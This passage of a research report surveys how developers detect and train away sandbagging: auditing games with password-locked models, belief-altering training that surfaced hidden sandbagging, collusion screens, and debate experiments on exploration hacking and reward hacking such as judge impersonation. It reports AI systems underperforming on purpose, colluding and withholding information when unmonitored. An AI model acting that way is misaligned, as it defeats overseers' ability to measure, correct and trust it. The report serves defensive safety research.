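| Model | What it was | Blue team's suspicion, first phase | Second phase |
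|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tests, trained to imitate a weaker model | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges only, overused double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded with layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

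The blue team classified only Oak correctly in the first phase, and only Cedar and Maple in the second. Guessing by coin toss would have got two or three right on average. The team was probably less sure than its reported confidence suggests, since the rules rewarded extreme confidence, but its first report did name Cedar as the only model fit for use.

Transcripts misled the team most. Cedar was deliberately underperforming, but it made the same kinds of mistakes as the weaker model it imitated, so its answers contained nothing suspicious. Two honest models, Baobab and Yew, did look suspicious. An automated tool flagged Baobab as aiming for a believable score because it had got almost exactly half of the science questions right. The team expected more of Yew because it appeared larger, but it was a copy of the small model they were using as a trusted point of comparison.

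Changing the prompt was no more reliable. The team tried sixteen instructions, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, and looked for unexpected improvements. Different honest models improved with different prompts, and some improved more than Cedar did. An eight-point gain helped the team identify Oak, but the team had no principled way to distinguish that gain from the harmless ones.

Probes did better. Cedar's probe scores were clearly raised on many tests and fell when researchers later supplied the password. The blue team noticed the raised scores but didn't trust them enough to act. It had some reason for caution, because double negatives also set off the probes, and Oak's probes did not respond even when the team told Oak to sandbag.

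Training on a single example worked best. It raised both sandbaggers to at least their full scores, and Cedar's large gains convinced the team. Oak would have gained 35 points on the hacking challenges, but the team ran out of time before it could train on them. Oak's password raised its score on the same challenges by only 13 points, which suggests that the example also taught it something new. Training on other tests did not improve Oak's hacking, so a tester has to know which ability to look for.

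Training also improved honest models. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, and the trusted model gained ten on a reasoning test. Several models became almost unbeatable at noughts and crosses because their opponent always played the same way, so they could copy the winning moves.

Taylor and colleagues tried adding noise to the models after the game, when they already knew which ones were sandbagging. The average improvement ratio was 1.09 on tests where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it wasn't, a far smaller effect than for models that had only been instructed to do badly. Training the models to stop refusing requests, which had worked in some earlier studies, didn't raise any scores.

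The blue team had done better in an easier trial game, where it caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no honest model. The honest models in that game had no misleading habits, and one of the sandbaggers sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes because it had learned from a model instructed to fail. Detectors can fail against models adapted to them.

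Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train models on correct examples from the dangerous-capability tests without first establishing which models are sandbagging. This training removes both deliberate and accidental underperformance, so false alarms don't matter. They still want better detection, because developers also need to know whether their models are scheming. They suggest using probes as a second line of defence once probes are more reliable.

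The recommendation makes sense where correct examples exist, but for open-ended research there may be no one who can supply them. A developer could instead reward good attempts, but if the model never makes one, there is nothing to reward. This is exploration hacking, which the next section covers.

The results come from one blue team and ten models, including those in the trial, and both sandbaggers in the main game started from the same Llama model. Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for their own reasons. But the red team trained its sandbaggers to fail without needing to reason about it, and a model that has to plan its failure in written reasoning may be easier to catch.

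### Changing what a model believes about the test

*Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, October 2026) tests for intent more directly by changing a model's beliefs about what is at stake. The method trains the model on many fictional documents written as if some claim were true. After this training, the model tends to treat the claim as true, whereas it may dismiss the same claim in a prompt as part of a test.

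In the sandbagging experiment, the model Kimi K2.6 answered ordinary data-analysis questions after a prompt gave it a hidden goal and an instruction to conceal that goal from its developers. In the flagged condition, each question came with a note saying that the task was a proxy for dangerous abilities and that a high score would count as a sign that the model could sabotage research. The plain condition had no note.

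Kimi initially sandbagged on 43 per cent of the flagged questions, and on 96 per cent after the researchers trained it on documents that made the note believable. It never sandbagged on the plain questions, before or after this training.

Kimi's answers to the plain questions show that it didn't lose ability or become generally lazy. Its written reasoning helps to explain the rise in sandbagging. Before the training, it accepted the note in 42 per cent of its attempts and sandbagged in almost all of these. In another 50 per cent, it doubted the note and nearly always answered honestly. After the training, it accepted the note in 96 per cent of its attempts and still sandbagged in almost all of these. Kimi therefore accepted the note more often, but its response when it did so stayed much the same. It already had a disposition to sandbag when it believed the note, which its doubts had been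 hiding.

The documents might teach the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Haroen and colleagues checked this in a related experiment on honesty. They took a version of GPT OSS 120B that earlier training had made seek rewards, and taught it that nobody was monitoring its conversations. It then withheld important information from a customer in 33 per cent of unmonitored conversations, up from 9 per cent, and in under 1 per cent of monitored ones. The same training didn't change the ordinary version of the model, and documents on an unrelated subject had no significant effect. These results make it less likely that the documents teach the behaviour, but nobody ran the same checks on the sandbagging test.

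If a model's behaviour doesn't change, that proves nothing, because the model may not have believed the documents or the stakes may have been too low. Haroen and colleagues also looked for models that faked good behaviour without being prompted to, and found none among thirteen. The experiment therefore detected a tendency that they had written into the prompt.

It may also be hard to use on real dangerous abilities, because a question about making a pathogen reveals its purpose even without a note. A developer who teaches models false claims makes it harder for later models to believe genuine promises, such as the offers of storage in the previous section.

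### Screening for coordination

None of these methods shows whether two participants are working together. Antitrust authorities use statistical screens to detect coordination by searching bids or prices for patterns that competition doesn't explain. Some screens compare suspected cartel members with other firms, and others look for patterns that a cartel would need to enforce its agreement. The sumo statistics and the peer-review detectors described earlier work similarly.

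Honest firms can easily fail a screen, since they may raise their prices together when their costs rise. Chassang and Ortner therefore favour safe tests, which a competing firm is almost certain to pass given enough data, whatever its costs and market conditions. They define a competing firm as one that maximises its current profit given what the others do. A safe test fails a firm only if its behaviour would not maximise its current profit under any plausible circumstances.

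Suppose a firm keeps bidding 100 for contracts that go to the lowest bidder. Past auctions show how often it would have won with a slightly different bid. The authority doesn't know the firm's costs, so it tries every possible cost. The table shows the average profit for three of them.

| Bid | Chance of winning | Cost of 80 | Cost of 90 | Cost of 98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 30% | 5.40 | 2.40 | 0.00 |
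| 100 | 10% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 102 | 9% | 1.98 | 1.08 | 0.36 |

A bid of 98 is more profitable than 100 if the cost is below 97, and a bid of 102 is more profitable than 100 if the cost is above 82, so 100 is never the most profitable bid. A cartel member might still bid 100, because undercutting the others would bring retaliation.

A firm that fails a safe test isn't necessarily colluding. It may have misjudged its rivals, made mistakes, or planned ahead in ways the basic test doesn't allow for, such as bidding below cost to gain experience. Cartels can adapt their bids to pass the test, but Chassang and Ortner cite a result that safe tests do not harm competitive industries or give firms new ways to collude. An unsafe test can help a cartel, which could use the threat of an investigation to discipline its members.

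A company can screen its critics for deliberate underperformance if it assigns them at random. Suppose twenty contractors review each other's programs, and critics normally report a flaw in one program out of five. One critic has reviewed 25 programs by the same proposer and reported nothing, although other critics find the usual number of flaws in that proposer's work. The chance of an honest critic having such a run is 0.8²⁵, or about 0.4 per cent. But there are 380 pairings of a critic with a proposer, so if each has had 25 reviews, one or two honest critics will probably have such a run too. To keep the chance of accusing any honest critic below 5 per cent, the company would have to wait for 41 reviews in a row with no reported flaw.

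Even then, the critic may be honest but bad at finding the kind of flaw this proposer makes. The evidence of a deal is stronger if the proposer is equally silent about flaws in the critic's programs, or if both start reporting flaws once they know they will not meet again.

### What a positive result justifies

How much a positive result means depends on how common the misconduct is. The calculation uses odds, meaning the probability that somebody is guilty divided by the probability that they are innocent:

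odds after the test = odds before × P(positive | guilty) / P(positive | innocent)

If a forced-choice test catches half of all fakers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine cases, a positive result multiplies the odds that someone is faking by 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees* (Darzi, Wang et al., 2025) reviewed 44 studies of people sent for assessment, typically by their insurers or employers, and found that between 17 and 67 per cent exaggerated their symptoms. The table applies the test to both figures and to a group in which 1 per cent are faking.

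| Share who are faking | Probability of faking after a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 17% | 67% | 10% |
| 67% | 95% | 52% |

The detection rates come from volunteers told to fake, so they may be different for real patients. But the pattern holds for any test of this quality. In the last group, someone who passes is still more likely than not to be faking.

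Chassang and Ortner give rough odds of guilt for the standards of proof in American law: better than 1 to 1 in ordinary civil cases, about 2 to 1 for "clear and convincing" evidence, and about 10 to 1 in criminal cases. A test result that multiplies the odds of guilt by ten meets the civil standard only if at least 9 per cent of the people tested are guilty, and the criminal standard only if at least half are.

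A more extreme result can make up for a low base rate. Suppose one examinee in a thousand is faking, and a fifth of fakers score 30 or less out of 100. A guesser has a 1 in 25,000 chance of scoring that low, so a faker is about 5,000 times as likely to do so. An examinee with such a score is therefore about five times as likely to be faking as guessing.

Several weaker results can do the same if they are independent. Two such results that each multiply the odds by ten raise a 1 per cent suspicion to about 50 per cent. But tests often make the same mistake. In the auditing games, honest Baobab looked suspicious in its transcripts, set off the probes and improved after training. If the blue team had treated these signs as independent and multiplied the odds by ten for each, it would have been wrongly confident that Baobab was underperforming on purpose.

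Nobody knows what share of AI systems would sandbag without being prompted or specially trained to. Suppose it is 1 per cent, and a company tests a thousand critics with a test as accurate as the forced-choice test. The test flags about 55 critics, of whom 5 are sandbagging and 50 are honest. If the company drops all 55, it loses ten honest critics for every sandbagger it removes, and five sandbaggers remain. If it instead has someone re-examine the programs those 55 approved, it covers half of the sandbaggers with about a twentieth of the work of re-examining the programs that all the critics approved.

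## Whether training on debate rewards removes deliberate losing

Debate looks well suited to training away sandbagging, because a critic that hides a flaw loses a debate it could have won, and the developer can train the critic to win. But unlike a contractual payment, which influences a participant that already wants it, a training reward reinforces some of the things the participant tries, and so changes the participant whether or not it wants the reward.

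### Training reinforces only what the critic tries

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and an algorithm adjusts its weights so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely and badly rewarded behaviour less likely. One common algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. An attempt with reward r_i gets the score

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

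where r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Attempts with positive scores become more likely.

Suppose the critic in the software example reviews the same flawed program eight times. If one attempt exposes the flaw and earns a reward of 1 while the other seven earn 0, the successful attempt scores 2.6 and the others −0.4 each, so the critic becomes more likely to expose such flaws. If it hides the flaw all eight times, every reward equals the average and the algorithm learns nothing from the group.

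A critic that exposes a flaw once in every thousand reviews has a 55 per cent chance of exposing at least one in 800 reviews. If the rate is one in a million, the chance is below 0.1 per cent, and training will probably not remove its habit of withholding flaws.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines exploration hacking as a system strategically changing what it tries during training to influence the result. In a debate, a critic could avoid raising a good objection so that training doesn't make it better at raising it. The definition also requires that the system be capable of the behaviour it avoids, so that a slightly different prompt or a small change to its weights would bring that behaviour out.

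Jang and colleagues trained models to resist reinforcement learning on some tasks while still performing well on others. Leading models without this training sometimes reasoned about holding back when they had enough information about how they were being trained, but they seldom turned the idea into a consistent plan.

Two debaters who both keep quiet about a flaw must do so very consistently for the collusion to survive training. Under constant-sum rewards, each earns 0.5 on average as long as neither mentions the flaw. If one mentions it by accident and wins, that debater earns 1, and training makes it more likely to mention the flaw again.

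### The guarantee that the safety case lacks

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The company trains the agent through debate and keeps training it during use. The argument makes four claims: the debaters have learned to play well, good play produces correct answers in all but a small share of cases, this share stays small during use, and the company can tolerate that many errors.

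Playing well means that the debaters have approximately reached a global equilibrium, where neither could gain much by switching to any other strategy. The company can observe only that rewards have stopped changing, which would also happen if both debaters had settled into never mentioning a certain kind of flaw. Buhl and colleagues therefore require an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the models are not missing substantial rewards by leaving strategies untried. The company then doesn't have to establish the models' intentions, which are much harder to define.

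A reader of the version UK AISI published online objected that the debaters could cooperate to deceive the judge. One of the authors shared this worry and replied that the exploration guarantee is meant to address it. A debater that deliberately ignores a flaw could have earned more in that debate by pointing it out, so verifying that no untried strategy would earn much more gives the developer some evidence against collusion. The author thought the same approach could in principle address collusion between the debaters and the judge, and that a much less capable judge might be unable to hack its own exploration anyway.

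The reply depends on the judge rewarding a debater who exposes the flaw. If the judge cannot follow the objection, the debaters lose no reward by keeping quiet about the flaw. Buhl and colleagues accept that the guarantee is much more useful when the developer has good reason to trust the reward.

Nobody yet knows how to obtain such a guarantee, which Buhl and colleagues call "a major gap in our current sketch". They list six early ideas:

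- train a second model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring;
- take the best of many attempts by a trusted model as a lower bound on what the debater should achieve;
- use the model's internal workings to explain whether training stopped at an equilibrium or because of poor exploration;
- look for signs in the weights that some additional training data would have an unusually large effect on the reward;
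- study models built to hack their exploration, to show that certain forms of training defeat them;
- hold the proposer fixed, train the critic further and see whether the proposer's reward falls.

The last idea is the easiest to try, but a colluding critic could pass the test, because the proposer's reward stays the same if the critic still never raises the hidden flaw. The test would be more convincing with a fresh critic from a different model. Comparison with a trusted model gives no information about flaws that only the stronger debater can find.

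Another reader argued that a complete solution to exploration hacking would be almost as hard as the whole problem of AI alignment. A system might know a password that the developer could check but that no realistic amount of trial and error would produce. To get the password, the developer would need a way to make the system share any knowledge the developer can verify. But the reader thought handling some cases, at some levels of ability, was "very doable". That weaker goal is closer to what a company needs for a critic of ordinary software.

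### A critic trained to defer

Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) tested how well training removes a critic's habit of letting lies pass. In their first experiment, a model whose weights stayed fixed answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and lied on half of them. The critic, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then agreed or disagreed with each answer.

The researchers first trained the critic to defer on health questions. They told it to be uncritical of health claims, collected its responses, and trained it on those responses with the instruction removed. They used only questions the critic could answer correctly by itself, so inability to answer did not explain why it agreed with a lie.

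A judge then gave the critic a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, except when the critic agreed with a lie about health. In that case, the judge gave 0 with probability c and 1 otherwise. Agreeing with such a lie therefore earned 1 − c on average, while catching it always earned 1. The researchers tried c values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.

The correct verdict was the best choice under all of these judges, so a critic that understood the rules and wanted the reward would have stopped deferring immediately, even at c = 0.1, where deferring earned 0.9. Training changed the critic much more slowly. The original model caught 56 per cent of the health lies, and learning to defer reduced this to 8 per cent. With a perfect judge (c = 1), the rate was about 58, 64 and 74 per cent in the last three measurements, and it was still rising when the experiment ended after 6,380 training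 steps. In a control run that started from the original model, the critic had levelled off near 90 per cent long before then.

The final measurement used only about 54 questions, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points, but the gap from the control is larger. The gap widened steadily as the judge became weaker. Brown and colleagues also used two language models as judges, and these performed slightly worse than artificial judges that caught the same share of lies. A language model may keep missing the same lies, which would give the critic a stable set of questions on which it could always defer without penalty, but Brown and colleagues did not test this explanation.

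A lower c reduces the average penalty for deferring, but it also changes how random the reward is. The variance is c(1 − c), which is 0.25 at c = 0.5 and 0.09 at c = 0.1. If randomness were the main obstacle, the judge with c = 0.5 should have done worst. Instead, the gap widened steadily, which suggests that the smaller penalty mattered more, though the experiment did not separate the two effects.

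This critic was not exploration hacking in the strict sense, because it had acquired a habit but had no plan to protect it. The researchers also used a variant of GRPO that discourages failures even when every attempt in a group fails. This made training more likely to remove the habit than ordinary GRPO would have been, but the habit remained.

### Two debaters told to underperform on one topic

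In their second experiment, Brown and colleagues trained both debaters. The proposer and the critic shared the weights of one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with different instructions for each role. Earlier training had made the model answer every question wrongly. The researchers now instructed the debaters to answer normally except on health questions, where they should always choose option A. In some versions they gave this as a plain order, and in others they asked the debaters to play a secretly misaligned AI.

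The debaters could change their answers in each round, and their rewards summed to zero. The judge was either a rule that checked for the right answer or one of several Qwen3 models of different sizes. Training lasted 256 steps of 128 debates each. About 14 per cent of the questions concerned health.

The proposer's accuracy recovered towards the original model's level on non-health topics, so training worked in general, but it recovered much more slowly on health questions. Longer debates reduced the recovery slightly on non-health topics and considerably more on health.

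Collusion was an early candidate explanation for the slow recovery, because every extra round gives two copies of a model another chance to settle on the same wrong answer. But the debaters agreed with each other less often on health questions than on other topics. They also followed the instruction clumsily. Brown and colleagues found that the debaters often revealed why they were choosing a wrong answer, and that the judges penalised them for it. This is good evidence that collusion did not cause the slow recovery here, but weak evidence about whether more capable copies could collude, because these debaters could barely carry out their own part.

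Long debates also make it harder for the algorithm to attribute the reward to the statement that earned it. That could explain the small loss on other topics, but probably not the much larger loss on health. The researchers therefore changed the share of health questions in training and repeated the runs with and without the instruction to underperform.

| Health questions in training | With the instruction | Without the instruction |
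|---|---|---|
| 14% | Health recovers much more slowly than other topics | Both recover quickly |
| 50% | Both recover at the same rate | Both recover quickly |
| None | Health barely improves | Health recovers almost as well as other topics |

Without the instruction, practice on history or physics also taught the model to answer health questions correctly, but the instruction almost stopped this transfer. The model's health answers improved slowly because it had to learn that subject separately, using a small share of the questions. Brown and colleagues call this generalisation splitting.

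Their explanation is that on a health question the model begins by reasoning about how to underperform. The rest of its answer depends on this reasoning, which never occurs on other topics, so training on those topics doesn't affect the answer. Asking the model to write a haiku before answering health questions did not have the same effect, so the split seems to require reasoning that bears on the answer.

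In *A Conceptual Framework for Reasoning about Exploration Hacking*, Brown and colleagues use this result to describe how training removes a behaviour. The training tasks must elicit the behaviour, and the model must sometimes fail to carry it out. That failure must change the reward, the algorithm must turn the difference in reward into a change in the weights, and the change in the weights must carry over to other tasks. The behaviour can survive if any of these steps fails. A perfectly consistent exploration hacker never fails to carry out its plan, and a weak judge makes the change in reward too small. The debaters told to choose A failed often, lost rewards and changed as a result, but their changes on other topics did not carry over to health.

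Deliberate losing can therefore survive training even if the model is bad at it and does not know how training works. This is worrying, but the evidence is preliminary. Brown and colleagues tested small models on question answering, which does not fully represent the work that debate is meant to help people check. They also induced the behaviour, through training in one experiment and instructions in the other, and tried no realistic countermeasures. They do not yet fully understand generalisation splitting and say that another explanation may be better.

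### What debate training achieved in mathematics

Google DeepMind researchers obtained a more encouraging result on a different failure, reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit its judge's errors instead of solving the problems it is given. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge, to see whether adding a critic would prevent this.

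The proposer wrote a solution, the critic attacked it, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. One model played both proposer and critic. For comparison, the researchers trained one proposer with the same judge but no critic, and another on the true answers with no judge.

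The best accuracy on new problems was 72.6 per cent without a critic, 74.7 per cent with one and 77.3 per cent with the true answers. Debate therefore closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45 per cent

of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the truth. The gain is only about two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to what happened afterwards. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the reward continued to rise. About 30 per cent of the way through training, some 90 per cent of the solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer who lacks the true answers can't tell when to stop training, so this stability is valuable.

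The critic often conceded early in training. By the end it rarely did, even when told to confirm correct solutions, because the reward for winning had overridden that instruction.

The researchers also told the proposer to give wrong answers and, in some runs, told the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. The proposer learned to ignore its instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. The critic, which faced a weaker judge in these runs, kept inventing errors despite training.

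Brown and colleagues' debaters kept underperforming on health for much longer. One likely reason is that DeepMind's instruction applied to every problem, so its model met the instruction constantly and had no separate set of honest problems on which to improve instead. This would also fit the finding that Brown and colleagues' debaters recovered when half of their questions concerned health. But the two experiments used different models, tasks and judges, so the comparison is only suggestive.

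Kenton and colleagues call their instructions a relatively mild test and leave to future work any misbehaviour that a model learned in earlier training. They did not test debaters that secretly coordinate or try to stop training from removing a habit. In a summary published under the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that debate depends on both sides trying to win. Their approach therefore starts with models that are not misaligned enough to collude and aims to keep them that way.

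In early trials of these experiments, the critic won almost every debate by writing long attacks that impressed the judge, which is the opposite fault from losing on purpose. The researchers then limited it to 150 words or fewer, which stopped it from dominating but may also prevent it from explaining a subtle flaw. According to Kenton and colleagues, similar work by Wells and colleagues found that accuracy rose while the critic increasingly exploited the judge. The benefit of debate training therefore seems to depend on how carefully the developer balances the contest.

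### Training several different models together

Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* proposes training a varied group of models and reinforcing the group's best attempt in every model. A model can then no longer preserve a habit by never deviating from it, because another model may find the behaviour it avoids.

Using copies of one model as critics adds nothing, as with comparing critics' findings. If five critics each hide half of all kinds of flaw and choose which kinds independently, all five will hide a given kind only about 3 per cent of the time. Five models from different developers will probably all hide it more often than this, since they learn from much of the same text.

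The developer also has to recognise the best attempt. A weak judge may choose the critic that bluffs best, and training will then teach every model the same bluff. With the weaker judge, DeepMind's critic invented quotations and put its claims in capital letters. The method is safer on programs with known flaws, where the developer can check which critic is right.

### Balancing the training topics

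Raising the share of health questions from 14 to 50 per cent (from about 18 to 64 in a batch of 128 debates) made performance on health questions recover as fast as on the other topics. Brown and colleagues do not consider this a realistic remedy, because they already knew which topic needed more questions.

A developer who suspects deliberate losing on many topics has to divide the training among them. With twenty topics, each gets 5 per cent of the debates, which is a smaller share than health had when performance on it recovered slowly. Extra training can make up for this, but it takes more compute.

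A critic might also hide flaws based on something other than the topic, for example only in programs by a certain proposer, or only when it believes the year is 2027 or later. The developer can vary names, dates and other details during training, but she can only vary the ones she thinks of. Balancing is therefore most useful once an audit or a statistical screen has shown where a critic finds too few flaws.

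### Reinforcing rare good attempts

If a critic almost never raises a good objection, the developer can plant flaws in programs, write objections to them, and train the critic to imitate those objections before reinforcement learning begins. The critic then doesn't have to discover the behaviour through exploration.

The evidence for this is the strongest of the three. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, training on examples from a much smaller model restored a suppressed coding ability within about 100 steps, although reinforcement learning had failed. The auditing games in the previous section support the same conclusion. In both cases, however, the underperformance came from special training, so it may have been easier to remove.

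Examples cannot cover flaws that no human knows about. Redwood Research suggests that once training has made a critic expose some flaws it meant to hide, the critic may still start exposing others, and training can then reinforce that behavior too. To prevent this, the critic would have to expose some flaws while continuing to hide the rest, which may be difficult to keep up.

Experiments on password-locked models give this idea mixed support. Training on good examples usually removed the underperformance, even on tasks unlike those in the examples. Reinforcement learning also worked with a reasonable number of attempts, but needed too many to suggest a rapid cascade. The models probably didn't understand that they were underperforming, so a model that planned to underperform might behave differently. Generalisation splitting is another reason for doubt, because it shows that practice on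 topics where the model is honest may not correct a topic where it underperforms. However, it doesn't show whether correcting one such topic would help with another.

Training also has to reward good objections. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the true answers and found that it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. A rare honest objection may therefore receive too little reward to be reinforced unless the developer checks the planted flaws herself.

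Training against misconduct can teach a model to hide it better. A developer can check for this by planting some kinds of flaw only in tests, never in training. If the critic improves on the kinds it trained on but not on the others, training has taught it which flaws to report without removing its habit of hiding flaws.
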